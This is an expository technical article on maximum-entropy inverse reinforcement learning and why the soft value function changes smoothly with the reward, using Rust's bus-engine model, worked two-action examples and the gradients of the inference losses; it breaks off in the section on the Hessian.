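# Smoothness of the soft value function and the stability of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

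## What does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning infer, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone, called the demonstrator, wants from a record of the situations they faced and the action they took in each. It represents what they want as a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and it assumes that they were trying to collect as much reward as possible over time. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning relaxes that assumption a little: the demonstrator takes better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities that follow a fixed formula. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called the method's "causal" variant the most popular formulation in the field. Economists had been using the same formula since the 1980s, and one of their first subjects, a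 man who looked after buses, is a convenient example for introducing the vocabulary.

### The decision process

Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine cost about $8,000 on average, but a worn engine costs more to run and may break down on the road. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used ten years of Zurcher's monthly records to look for the costs under which his decisions would have been the best available.

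Zurcher's problem is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of choice over time. The state s is the mileage since the last engine replacement, and the action a is to keep the engine or replace it. The reward r(s,a) is what the demonstrator receives for taking action a in state s, which here is the negative of a cost. The transition kernel P(s′|s,a) gives the probabilities of the next state s′. Replacing the engine resets the mileage to zero, while keeping it lets the mileage grow by an uncertain amount. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t months away by γᵗ.

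A policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the discounted total reward that the demonstrator can expect from state s onward. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

E is the average over next states, weighted by the transition kernel. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A policy is hard-optimal if it takes only actions with the highest Q in each state.

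### The inverse problem

The forward problem is to find a policy given a reward. Rust remarked in a footnote that his paper could be viewed as solving the "inverse" problem. Machine learning researchers took up the problem under its present name in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave two uses for it: learning a skill from an expert, and finding out which reward a natural system is optimising.

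If the demonstrator is hard-optimal, the inverse problem has far too many solutions. When the reward is zero everywhere, every action has the same Q, so any record of behaviour is optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives this as the standard degenerate case. Excluding the zero reward does not help much. Even if the observer knows the single best action in each state, a reward that gives that action the same positive amount in every state, and gives all other actions zero, reproduces the behaviour whatever the amount is. This is a special case of an observation in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). The observer therefore learns which action is best but almost nothing about how much better it is.

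Hard optimality is also too strict to fit real records. It typically picks one action per state and gives every other action probability zero, so a single odd decision rules out every reward except those that produce ties. For one bus model in Zurcher's fleet, the mileage at 33 engine replacements ranged from 121,300 to 387,300. No policy that depends only on mileage and always takes the one best action could produce that spread. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the problem of statistical degeneracy.

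### The entropy bonus and the soft Bellman equation

The maximum-entropy model deals with the strictness, and with part of the ambiguity, by giving the demonstrator a bonus for spreading probability over several actions. The measure of spread is entropy, H(q) = −Σₐ q(a) log q(a). It is zero when one action has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. The demonstrator now chooses the policy π that maximises

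E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where the temperature α sets the weight of the bonus.

The step from this objective to a formula for behaviour is short, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets it out for α = 1. Take the values of the next states as given for a moment, so that the numbers Q(s,a) are fixed. In state s the demonstrator then has to choose probabilities q(a), adding up to one, that maximise

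Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) − α Σₐ q(a) log q(a)

Differentiate with respect to q(a), with a multiplier η for the condition that the probabilities add up to one, and set the result to zero: Q(s,a) − α log q(a) − α − η = 0. Hence log q(a) equals Q(s,a)/α plus a term that is the same for every action, and q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). Dividing by the total turns these weights into probabilities. Now substitute them back into the objective. The Q terms cancel, and what remains is the logarithm of that total, times α:

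V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

This is the soft Bellman equation, and its solution V is the soft value function. The probabilities are the soft-optimal policy, also known as the softmax policy:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

V appears on both sides of the soft Bellman equation because Q includes the value of the next state, so we must solve for it. When γ is below 1 and there are finitely many actions, the equation has exactly one bounded solution.

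The log-sum-exp expression is a rounded version of the maximum. It is never smaller than the largest Q, and with n actions it exceeds the largest Q by at most α log n. Every action now has positive probability, so no record is impossible. The zero reward has lost its power to explain everything, too: if every state offers the same number of actions, it implies a demonstrator who picks among them uniformly at random, and a record full of consistent choices is evidence against it. (Some different rewards do still lead to identical softmax policies.)

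The temperature α has the same units as the reward. If one action's Q is higher than another's by α, the demonstrator is e (about 2.7) times as likely to choose it. As α falls towards zero, the soft Bellman equation approaches the ordinary one and the demonstrator almost always takes the best action. As α grows, the choice approaches uniformly random. Doubling α and all rewards leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot determine both the temperature and the scale of the rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in units of the temperature.

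### A two-action example

The smallest case with anything to infer has one state and two actions. The first action has reward 0 and the second has reward θ, an unknown number that may be negative. Let γ be 0, so that each decision stands alone. The formulas become

V(θ) = α log(1 + exp(θ/α))

p(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ/α))

where p is the probability of the second action. (A positive γ would multiply V by 1/(1−γ) and leave p alone, because both actions lead back to the same state.) For θ = 1 the temperature has this effect:

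| Temperature α | Probability of the second action | Soft value V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.313 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 7.444 |

At α = 10 nearly all of the value is entropy bonus; the expected reward is only 0.525.

Solving for θ gives θ = α log(p/(1−p)). An observer who knows α is 1 and sees the demonstrator choose the second action 73 times in 100 infers that θ is about 1. If the demonstrator had been hard-optimal, it would have chosen the second action all 100 times, and the observer could have concluded only that θ is not negative.

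### Where the model came from

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues modeled the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route by features such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns. An earlier approach required the model's average feature counts to match those of the drivers. Many distributions over routes meet this requirement, so Ziebart and colleagues used entropy to choose among them, rather than starting from an entropy bonus. They took the distribution with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the match. In that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 drivers on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with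 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time.

On a road map, each action leads reliably to one place. Where transitions are random, the 2008 model is biased towards risk, because it weights an action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that may follow, and high rewards dominate that average. For example, suppose one action gives a certain reward of 0 and another gives 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 0, but at temperature 1 the 2008 formula gives the risky action a probability of 0.79. Gleave and Toyer trace this bias to the model's use of the entropy of the whole trajectory, which includes the randomness of the environment as well as the demonstrator's.

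Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) removed the bias in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. A future state cannot influence an action taken before it occurs, so causal entropy counts only the uncertainty of each action given what the demonstrator has seen so far. Maximising it under the same feature constraints leads to the soft Bellman recursion, which gives the gamble above its probability of one half.

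Rust had derived the same probabilities 23 years earlier by assuming that none of Zurcher's choices were random. In his model each action carries a shock ε(a), an extra bit of utility that the demonstrator sees and the observer does not. Zurcher takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), and he looks erratic only because the observer can't see the shocks. Rust let the shocks be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale also has a Gumbel distribution. If the shocks have mean zero and scale α, the expected value of the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a) is α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α), and the probability that a given action has the largest value is its softmax probability. With two actions, Zurcher chooses the second whenever the difference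 between the shocks is less than θ. That difference has a logistic distribution, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, so the probability that he chooses the second action is p(θ).

Kang proves in general that, at unit scale, Rust's kind of model, which economists call dynamic discrete choice, has the same Q and the same policy as the entropy-regularised model, so both generate the same distribution of records. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, maximum causal entropy inference and Rust's fitting procedure also follow the same gradient to maximise the same likelihood. The recursive logit model of route choice, used in transport research, belongs to the same family, with outgoing road links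 as its actions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains the connection.

The traditions disagree about what the randomness means. Rawat and Rust interpret the entropy term as the average of rewards that the observer cannot see, and they doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policy. Gleave and Toyer treat it as an allowance for mistakes. Records of states and actions cannot be used to distinguish these interpretations, because both give the same probabilities. The difference matters for helping the demonstrator, because correcting apparent errors would benefit someone who had made mistakes but leave someone with hidden reasons worse off.

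### Continuous, Lipschitz, differentiable, smooth

The hard and soft models also differ, to varying degrees, in how behaviour responds to a slight change in the reward. One can picture a function as the height of a road plotted against distance.

A continuous function has no jumps, so a short enough step changes its value by as little as one likes. A Lipschitz function also has a maximum steepness. If a road is nowhere steeper than 1 in 10, for example, travelling a hundred metres changes the height by at most ten. The square root of x is continuous at zero but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near zero. A Lipschitz function can still have kinks, which are points where the slope changes abruptly. A differentiable function has no kinks, because it has a definite slope at every point. A smooth function, in the sense used here, is a differentiable function whose slope is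 itself Lipschitz, so there is a limit to how fast the slope can change. The function |x| to the power 1.5 is differentiable but not smooth, because its slope changes at an unlimited rate near zero. On a bounded interval, a smooth function is also continuous, Lipschitz and differentiable.

In the two-action example, the hard-optimal value is the larger of 0 and θ, which is Lipschitz but has a kink at θ = 0. The hard-optimal policy is not even continuous, because the probability of the second action jumps from 0 to 1 as θ passes zero. Cao and colleagues note that in decision processes generally, the best action typically does not vary smoothly with the reward, the discount factor or the transition kernel. Both soft formulas are smooth at any positive temperature, although at a low temperature the policy and the slope of the value change rapidly near θ = 0.

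### Imitation and the reward itself

How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. An observer who only wants to imitate the demonstrator needs only the behaviour. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a policy that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts receives the same average reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Even large errors in the inferred weights don't reduce the imitator's reward as long as the feature counts match.

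Someone who wants to know what the demonstrator values has no such protection, because they usually want to use that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which had been among the highest in the world for so long that past data held little variation to learn from. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the owners would do under other taxes. An error in the estimated preferences carries over into such a forecast, even if the model reproduces past purchases perfectly.

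The two-action example shows how large the difference can be. At temperature 1, a demonstrator who takes the second action 99% of the time has θ = 4.6, and one who takes it 99.9% of the time has θ = 6.9. An imitator who confuses the two will choose wrongly less than once in a hundred decisions. But if the reward of the first action rises from 0 to 6, the first demonstrator will take the second action 20% of the time, and the other will take it 71% of the time.

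## Why does the soft value function change smoothly with the reward?

In the two-action example, V has a formula, and differentiating it shows that V is smooth. Most decision processes have no such formula, and their soft value function is defined as the solution of the soft Bellman equation. An equation made up of smooth functions can have a solution that isn't smooth. For example, x³ and θ are both smooth, but the solution of x³ = θ, the cube root of θ, has an infinite slope at θ = 0.

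The proof that the soft value function V changes smoothly with the reward has two steps. Discounting ensures that V exists, is unique and changes by a limited amount when the reward changes. The log-sum-exp expression then makes V differentiable with respect to the reward.

### Existence, uniqueness and the Lipschitz bound

For a given reward, let T be the operation that takes a guess V for the values of all the states and returns a new guess:

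(TV)(s) = α log Σₐ exp((r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)])/α)

V solves the soft Bellman equation exactly when TV = V, so the solution is also called the fixed point of T. ‖V − W‖ denotes the largest gap, over all states, between two guesses V and W.

Suppose that gap is d. The averages of V and W over next states then differ by at most d, and after discounting by at most γd, so each Q computed from V is within γd of the Q computed from W. The log-sum-exp has two properties that matter here. Raising one of its inputs never lowers the result, and adding a constant to all of its inputs adds the same constant to the result. If every input moves by at most γd, the result therefore moves by at most γd too:

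‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point. If we start from any guess and apply T repeatedly, each step is at most γ times as long as the one before, so the guesses converge to a fixed point. There can't be a second one, because γ is below 1 and T would have to shrink the gap between the two points while leaving both unchanged. Applying T repeatedly is also a practical way to compute V. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error of any starting guess to less than 1% of its original size.

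Now change the reward from r to r′, and let V and V′ be the two solutions. Adding and subtracting one intermediate term gives

‖V − V′‖ ≤ ‖T_r V − T_r V′‖ + ‖T_r V′ − T_r′ V′‖ ≤ γ ‖V − V′‖ + ‖r − r′‖

The first term is small because T_r is a contraction. In the second term the future values are the same and only the immediate rewards differ, so the two properties of the log-sum-exp limit it to the largest change in the reward. Moving γ‖V − V′‖ to the left-hand side yields

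‖V − V′‖ ≤ ‖r − r′‖ / (1−γ)

The soft value function is therefore Lipschitz in the reward, with constant 1/(1−γ). This is the smallest possible constant, because adding c to every reward raises V by exactly c/(1−γ) in every state. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in each reward can shift V by 1.

The same bound holds for Q. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) proved it in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to find out whether a learner with nearly correct reward parameters also behaves nearly correctly. In *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) show that if the reward is linear in parameters θ and no feature vector is longer than K, then Q changes by at most K/(1−γ) times the change in θ. They also show that, at temperature 1, the action probabilities in a state change in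 total by no more than the largest change in Q. At temperature α, the limit is the largest change in Q divided by α, so the policy is Lipschitz in the reward with constant 1/(α(1−γ)).

Kamalaruban and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for behaviour. Their bound on the difference in expected reward between two learners grows with the square root of the difference between their parameters, so a hundredfold cut in the parameter difference reduces the bound only tenfold. The square root appears because one step of the proof replaces the distance between two policies with 1. Keeping the distance in that step, the same inequalities give a bound proportional to the parameter difference.

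The same steps work with the ordinary maximum in place of the logarithm and exponential, because it also never falls when an input rises, and adding a constant to all its inputs adds the same constant to its output. The hard value function therefore exists, is unique and is Lipschitz in the reward, with the same constant 1/(1−γ). Norets (2010), in *Continuity and differentiability of expected value functions in dynamic discrete choice models*, used this contraction to prove that hard value functions are continuous in the state and the parameters together, which economists had sometimes assumed without justification. He also covered models in which utility has no upper limit, where the largest gap between two guesses may be infinite. For these, he measured gaps relative to a weight that grows with the state, and used the fact that several applications of the Bellman operation together form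 a contraction.

Lipschitz continuity, then, does not separate the soft value function from the hard one. The difference lies in their derivatives.

### Differentiating a fixed point

The usual tool for differentiating the solution of an equation is the implicit function theorem. We can write the soft Bellman equation as F(V,r) = V − T_r V = 0. If F has continuous derivatives and its derivative with respect to V is invertible at the solution, then V is a differentiable function of r nearby. The equation x³ − θ = 0 fails the invertibility condition at x = 0, because the derivative with respect to x is 3x², which is zero there. Its solution, the cube root of θ, is not differentiable at θ = 0.

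For the soft Bellman equation the derivative with respect to V is easy to find. If Q(s,a) rises slightly and the other inputs stay put, the log-sum-exp rises at the rate

exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/α) = π(a|s)

The temperature in front of the logarithm has cancelled the one inside the exponential. V(s′) enters Q(s,a) with the coefficient γP(s′|s,a), so by the chain rule

∂(TV)(s)/∂V(s′) = γ Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) = γ P^π(s,s′)

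Here P^π is the policy's transition matrix, whose entries give the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step when the demonstrator follows π. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, prove this result for problems in which one party adjusts a reward and another responds with the soft-optimal policy. The first party needs to know how the response will change, which requires the derivative of V.

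The derivative of F with respect to V is therefore I − γP^π, where I is the identity matrix. Its inverse is the series

I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …

which converges because each row of (P^π)ᵏ adds up to 1, so each row of the corresponding term adds up to γᵏ. This works for every reward and every positive temperature. Discounting rules out the trouble that x³ = θ has at zero.

It remains to compute the derivative itself. Let the reward change from r to r + εh, where h assigns a number to every action in every state and ε is small. For example, h could be 1 for one particular action and 0 for everything else. The implicit function theorem gives the rate of change of V as ε moves away from zero:

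DV[h] = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ h^π, where h^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) h(s,a)

Expanding the inverse as a series turns this into a familiar quantity:

DV[h](s) = E^π[ Σₜ γᵗ h(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

DQ[h](s,a) = h(s,a) + γ E[DV[h](s′)]

The derivative of the soft value function with respect to the reward, in the direction h, is the expected discounted sum of h, without an entropy bonus, under the soft-optimal policy for the original reward.

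In the case of Zurcher's buses, let h be −1 for replacing an engine and 0 for keeping it, so that ε is a small rise in the price of a rebuilt engine. For each dollar of the rise, V falls by the expected discounted number of future replacements. Zurcher would respond to the higher price by replacing engines a little later, but for a small rise this would save him next to nothing. His old policy was the best one for the old price, and a small change to an optimal policy changes its value only by an amount of order ε². Economists call this the envelope theorem.

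When every state has a single best action, the same calculation works for the hard value function. The derivative of a maximum is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the others, so the formula for DV[h] holds with the hard-optimal policy in place of π. When two actions tie for best, the maximum has no derivative and the implicit function theorem no longer applies. With finitely many states and actions, the hard value of a state is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the reward, one for each deterministic policy, so it is piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet. Ties are rare among all possible rewards, but a fitting procedure that searches through rewards can easily encounter them.

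### How the temperature sets the curvature

The temperature does not appear explicitly in the first derivatives. It enters when the policy itself starts to move. Taking logarithms in the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α, and differentiating in the direction h gives

D log π(a|s)[h] = (DQ[h](s,a) − DV[h](s)) / α = A_h(s,a) / α

A_h is the advantage of an action with respect to h: how much more of h the demonstrator can expect by taking action a now than by drawing an action from the policy as usual. Yang and colleagues obtain the same factor 1/α in their derivative of the policy. Differentiating DV[h] once more, and using the fact that the advantages in each state average to zero, leads to

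D²V[h,h](s) = (1/α) E^π[ Σₜ γᵗ A_h(sₜ,aₜ)² ]

The curvature of V is thus a discounted sum of squared advantages, divided by the temperature α. It is never negative, so V is convex in the reward. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) derive the corresponding formula for problems with a fixed number of steps, where the curvature becomes the Hessian of their inference loss. They also find that third derivatives contain a factor of 1/α².

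A change of units explains these powers. Multiplying the temperature and all the rewards by the same factor multiplies V by that factor, so the soft value of r at temperature α is α times the soft value of r/α at temperature 1. Each time we differentiate with respect to r, the chain rule gives a factor of 1/α. The first factor cancels the α in front, so the slope has no factor of 1/α, the curvature has one, and the third derivative has two.

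Because the curvature of V is bounded, its gradient is Lipschitz, so V is smooth in the strict sense. Anahtarci and colleagues prove a Lipschitz constant for temperature 1 that simplifies to K²/(1−γ)³. For a general temperature α, the constant becomes K²/(α(1−γ)³). This bound grows rapidly as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because 1−γ is cubed in the denominator. With K = α = 1, the bound is 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000,000 at γ = 0.99.

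### The kink in the two-action example

With a positive γ, the soft value in the two-action example is

V(θ) = α log(1 + exp(θ/α)) / (1−γ)

Its slope is p/(1−γ), where p is the probability of the second action. This agrees with the general formula, since p/(1−γ) is the expected discounted number of times that the demonstrator takes that action. Its curvature is p(1−p)/(α(1−γ)). At θ = 0 the demonstrator is indifferent between the actions, p is one half, and the curvature reaches its maximum. For γ = 0.9:

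| Temperature α | V at θ = 0 | Slope at θ = 0 | Curvature at θ = 0 | Curvature at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.93 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 5 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 0.0693 | 5 | 250 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |

At every temperature α > 0, the slope of V rises from near 0 when θ is very negative to near 10 when θ is very positive. Lowering α narrows the range of θ over which the slope changes. Most of the rise, from 1 to 9, happens over an interval about 4.4α wide. As α approaches 0, V approaches max(0,θ)/(1−γ), which has a kink at θ = 0, where the slope jumps from 0 to 10.

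The factor 1/α describes the worst case, where the actions are nearly tied. Away from ties, lowering α makes V less curved, as the last column shows, because the demonstrator hardly ever takes the inferior action and a small change in θ does not alter that.

The curvature at the tie is also far below the general bound: at temperature 1, the curvature is 2.5 and the bound is 1,000. The bound has to hold even when one action changes how much of h the demonstrator collects for many periods. Here both actions lead back to the same state, so an advantage never exceeds 1.

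### Norets on hard choices with random shocks

Rust's model has no entropy bonus. Its smoothness comes from averaging over the shocks, which turns the maximum into the log-sum-exp. In 1988 Rust proved that the expected value function is differentiable in the parameters when the shocks are added to utility and are independent of the past given the observed state. Norets looked for more general conditions, starting with an example where every ingredient of the model is smooth but the expected value function is not differentiable.

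In each period an agent chooses between a utility of θ₁s and a utility of θ₂, where s is a fresh random draw. When θ₁ is 0, the draw has no effect on utility, and the expected value of the future is

max(0,θ₂)/(1−γ)

This is the running example at temperature zero, with the same kink.

Random states smooth the value function only to the extent that they change which action is best. Suppose, for example, that s is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and θ₁ is positive. As long as θ₂ lies between −θ₁ and θ₁, the expected value is (θ₁+θ₂)²/(4θ₁(1−γ)), a parabola in θ₂ with curvature 1/(2θ₁(1−γ)). The coefficient θ₁ therefore acts like the temperature. At γ = 0.9, the curvature is 5 for θ₁ = 1 and 50 for θ₁ = 0.1, and it grows without limit as θ₁ approaches zero.

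Norets then worked out what the implicit function theorem requires in such a model. The unknown is now the function v(s,d), which gives the expected future value of decision d in state s. The Bellman operation must be differentiable at the true v and at every continuous function close to it. He shows that this requires the best action to be unique with probability one for each of these functions. If two actions tie on a set of states that has positive probability, raising the first action's future value slightly on that set raises the maximum, but lowering it slightly leaves the maximum unchanged because the second action still attains it. The rates of change in the two directions differ, so there is no derivative.

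Requiring a unique best action under the true v is a mild condition, but requiring one under every small alteration of v is a strong condition that fails in models where every state variable affects the transition probabilities. The proof constructs an alteration that breaks it. If the best action is not the same everywhere, the agent is close to indifferent between two actions somewhere in the state space. Around such a state, the alteration raises the future value of the second-best action by just enough to create an exact tie throughout a small ball, and it fades out continuously beyond the ball. The altered function can be arbitrarily close to v, and the tie still occurs with positive probability.

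This construction requires adjusting future values separately at each state. It fails if some state variable ε affects utility today but not what happens next, because neither an action's future value nor any adjustment to it can then depend on ε. Two actions tie only if the difference between their utilities today equals a number c fixed by the other variables. If ε has a continuous distribution and changes that difference, the probability that the difference equals c is zero for any c.

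Rust's shocks are variables of this kind, because the difference between two of them has a logistic distribution, which gives no single number positive probability. Economists already used such shocks to keep every observed choice possible, and Norets gave them a second reason, which is that the shocks make the value function smooth.

His conditions are looser than Rust's. In one of his examples, a person chooses between full-time work, part-time work and leisure. A shock to the utility of work persists from one period to the next, so it affects transitions, while a shock to the utility of leisure is new each period. Both shocks enter utility through an exponential rather than additively. The leisure shock alone is enough to make the expected value function differentiable, even though there are three actions.

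Norets shows that the implicit function theorem does not apply without such variables, but he does not show that the derivative does not exist. He thought it unlikely that value functions would often be differentiable where the theorem does not apply, but he left open whether more structure could make them differentiable, for example in two-action models where value rises steadily with the state.

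The soft Bellman equation does not have this difficulty because its unknown V depends only on the observed state, and the log-sum-exp has already averaged over the shocks. If two actions have equal Q, the policy gives them equal probability and the derivative still exists.

### Continuous states, kernel rewards and no discounting

So far the sets of states and actions have been finite, except for the states in Norets's models. With a continuous state such as exact mileage, V and r are functions rather than lists of numbers, and differentiability needs a stronger definition. A map is Fréchet differentiable if it has a linear approximation whose error, divided by the size of the change in the input, goes to zero as that change shrinks, at the same rate in all directions.

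The log-sum-exp meets this standard because, if all its inputs change by at most δ, the error of the linear approximation is at most δ²/(2α) in every state. The series for the inverse of I − γP^π still converges, because averaging over next states never increases a function's largest value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* works in this setting, with a general state space, finitely many actions and an infinite discounted horizon, and establishes differentiability in the transition kernel as well as in the reward. To first order, a small change Δ in the kernel has the same effect on V as adding γ Σ Δ(s′|s,a)V(s′) to the reward, with an integral in place of the sum when states are continuous.

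Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also allow continuous actions, such as a steering angle, for which an integral replaces the sum inside the logarithm. They consider a fixed number of steps, which simplifies the proof. In the last step V is an explicit function of the reward, so one can differentiate it directly and then work backwards one step at a time, without the implicit function theorem. At temperature zero, where there is no entropy bonus, a best action may not exist when the actions are continuous, unless one adds assumptions about the action set, the rewards and the transitions. At positive temperatures, the softmax formula defines the policy for any bounded reward.

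Another extension, by Anahtarci and colleagues, takes the reward from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space instead of fixing a short list of features in advance. Such a space is a family of functions built from a measure of similarity between situations, and it can have infinitely many dimensions. (This "kernel" is unrelated to the transition kernel.) The demonstrators belong to a large population in which each member responds to the distribution of all the others, a set-up known as a mean-field game. Once the observed distribution is held fixed, each member faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Anahtarci and colleagues prove that V and Q are Fréchet differentiable in the reward parameters, using the same implicit-function argument as above. The infinite dimension adds little difficulty here, because states and actions are finite and the parameters influence V only through the finitely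 many numbers r(s,a).

The argument is harder without a discount factor. If the demonstrator maximises the average reward per period, γ is in effect 1. Adding a constant to a guess V then adds the same constant to TV, so two guesses that differ by a constant never get closer, and T is not a contraction. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, recover a contraction from the randomness of the transitions, using a minorisation condition. In its simplest form, the condition is that for every state and action, the next state comes with probability at least ε from a single distribution that is the same for all of them. Subtracting this common part from the transition kernel leaves weights that add up to only 1−ε, which can replace γ in the contraction argument. Alkır and colleagues again obtain Fréchet differentiability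 for kernel rewards. The bounds now depend on how thoroughly the process mixes, because 1/(1−γ) is replaced by 1/ε, which is large when ε is small.

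## What does reward inference use these derivatives for?

To infer a reward, the observer writes it as r_θ(s,a), where θ is a list of adjustable parameters, and searches for the θ whose soft-optimal policy best fits the record. In the simplest case the reward is linear, r_θ(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ lists the features of a situation, such as the miles of interstate on a taxi route. The first derivatives of V give the direction in which to change θ, and the second derivatives limit how far θ can move before that direction is no longer accurate.

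### Two measures of fit

Maximum likelihood, the usual criterion in statistics, picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. That is the same as minimising the negative log-likelihood

L_ML(θ) = −Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where Ê is the average over the recorded trajectories. (Econometricians usually leave out the weights γᵗ, but with them the comparison below is exact.) The second criterion, the min-max loss, compares two amounts of reward. If all trajectories start in the same state s₀, it is

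L_MM(θ) = V_θ(s₀) − Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) ]

The first term is the highest expected total that any policy can achieve under r_θ, including the entropy bonus. The second is what the demonstrator collected. A candidate reward fits badly if it implies that the demonstrator could have done much better. The name refers to the maximum over policies that defines V_θ(s₀) and the observer's minimisation over rewards.

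In the two-action example with γ = 0 and 73 choices of the second action in 100, the min-max loss is α log(1 + exp(θ/α)) − 0.73θ. The negative log-likelihood, multiplied by α, is the same expression. To see how the two losses compare in longer problems, start from the formula for the soft-optimal policy:

−α log π(aₜ|sₜ) = V(sₜ) − r(sₜ,aₜ) − γE[V(s′)|sₜ,aₜ]

Multiply by γᵗ and add up over a trajectory. If the expected value of the next state always equalled the value of the state that actually came next, all the V terms after the first would cancel. What remains in general is

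α L_ML(θ) = L_MM(θ) + Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ ( V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′)|sₜ,aₜ] ) ]

The last term measures how much better the next states turned out than the demonstrator could have expected. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the undiscounted version of this identity to establish when the two losses are equivalent. With deterministic transitions the term is zero, so the losses agree on any record. They also agree with random transitions if the data are unlimited, because the term then averages to zero. Both losses are then lowest for the rewards whose trajectory distributions are closest to the demonstrator's in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero only if they are the same. This holds even if no reward under consideration would produce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. On a finite record with random transitions, the two losses differ.

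### The gradient

The derivative of V in the direction h is the expected discounted total of h under the soft-optimal policy. Taking each feature in turn as h gives the gradient of the min-max loss:

∇L_MM(θ) = E^π_θ[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ] − Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ]

The gradient is the model's feature totals minus the demonstrator's. If the model's taxi drivers cover more interstate than the real ones, the observer lowers the reward for interstate. The search ends when the totals match, the requirement Ziebart and colleagues started from in 2008. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) proves that, for discounted problems with a linear reward, minimising L_MM is the dual of maximising entropy subject to matching feature totals, and that both problems have the same optimal value. For a nonlinear reward, the gradient of r_θ with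 respect to θ replaces φ.

By the envelope theorem, the formula contains no derivative of the policy, even though the policy changes with θ. An observer who can simulate the model's policy can therefore estimate the gradient by counting features in the simulations.

The gradient of the likelihood is harder to compute when transitions are random. The formula for the change in log π gives the gradient of αL_ML as minus the average of Σₜ γᵗ A_φ(sₜ,aₜ) over the record, where the feature advantage A_φ(s,a) is the advantage of action a with respect to each feature. Computing this gradient requires the derivative of V at every state in the record, not only at the start.

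### The Hessian

In the min-max loss the record appears only in a term that is linear in θ, so it has no effect on the Hessian. All of the curvature comes from V. For a problem with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

H(θ) = (1/α) Cov(Z), where Z = Σₜ A_φ(sₜ,aₜ)

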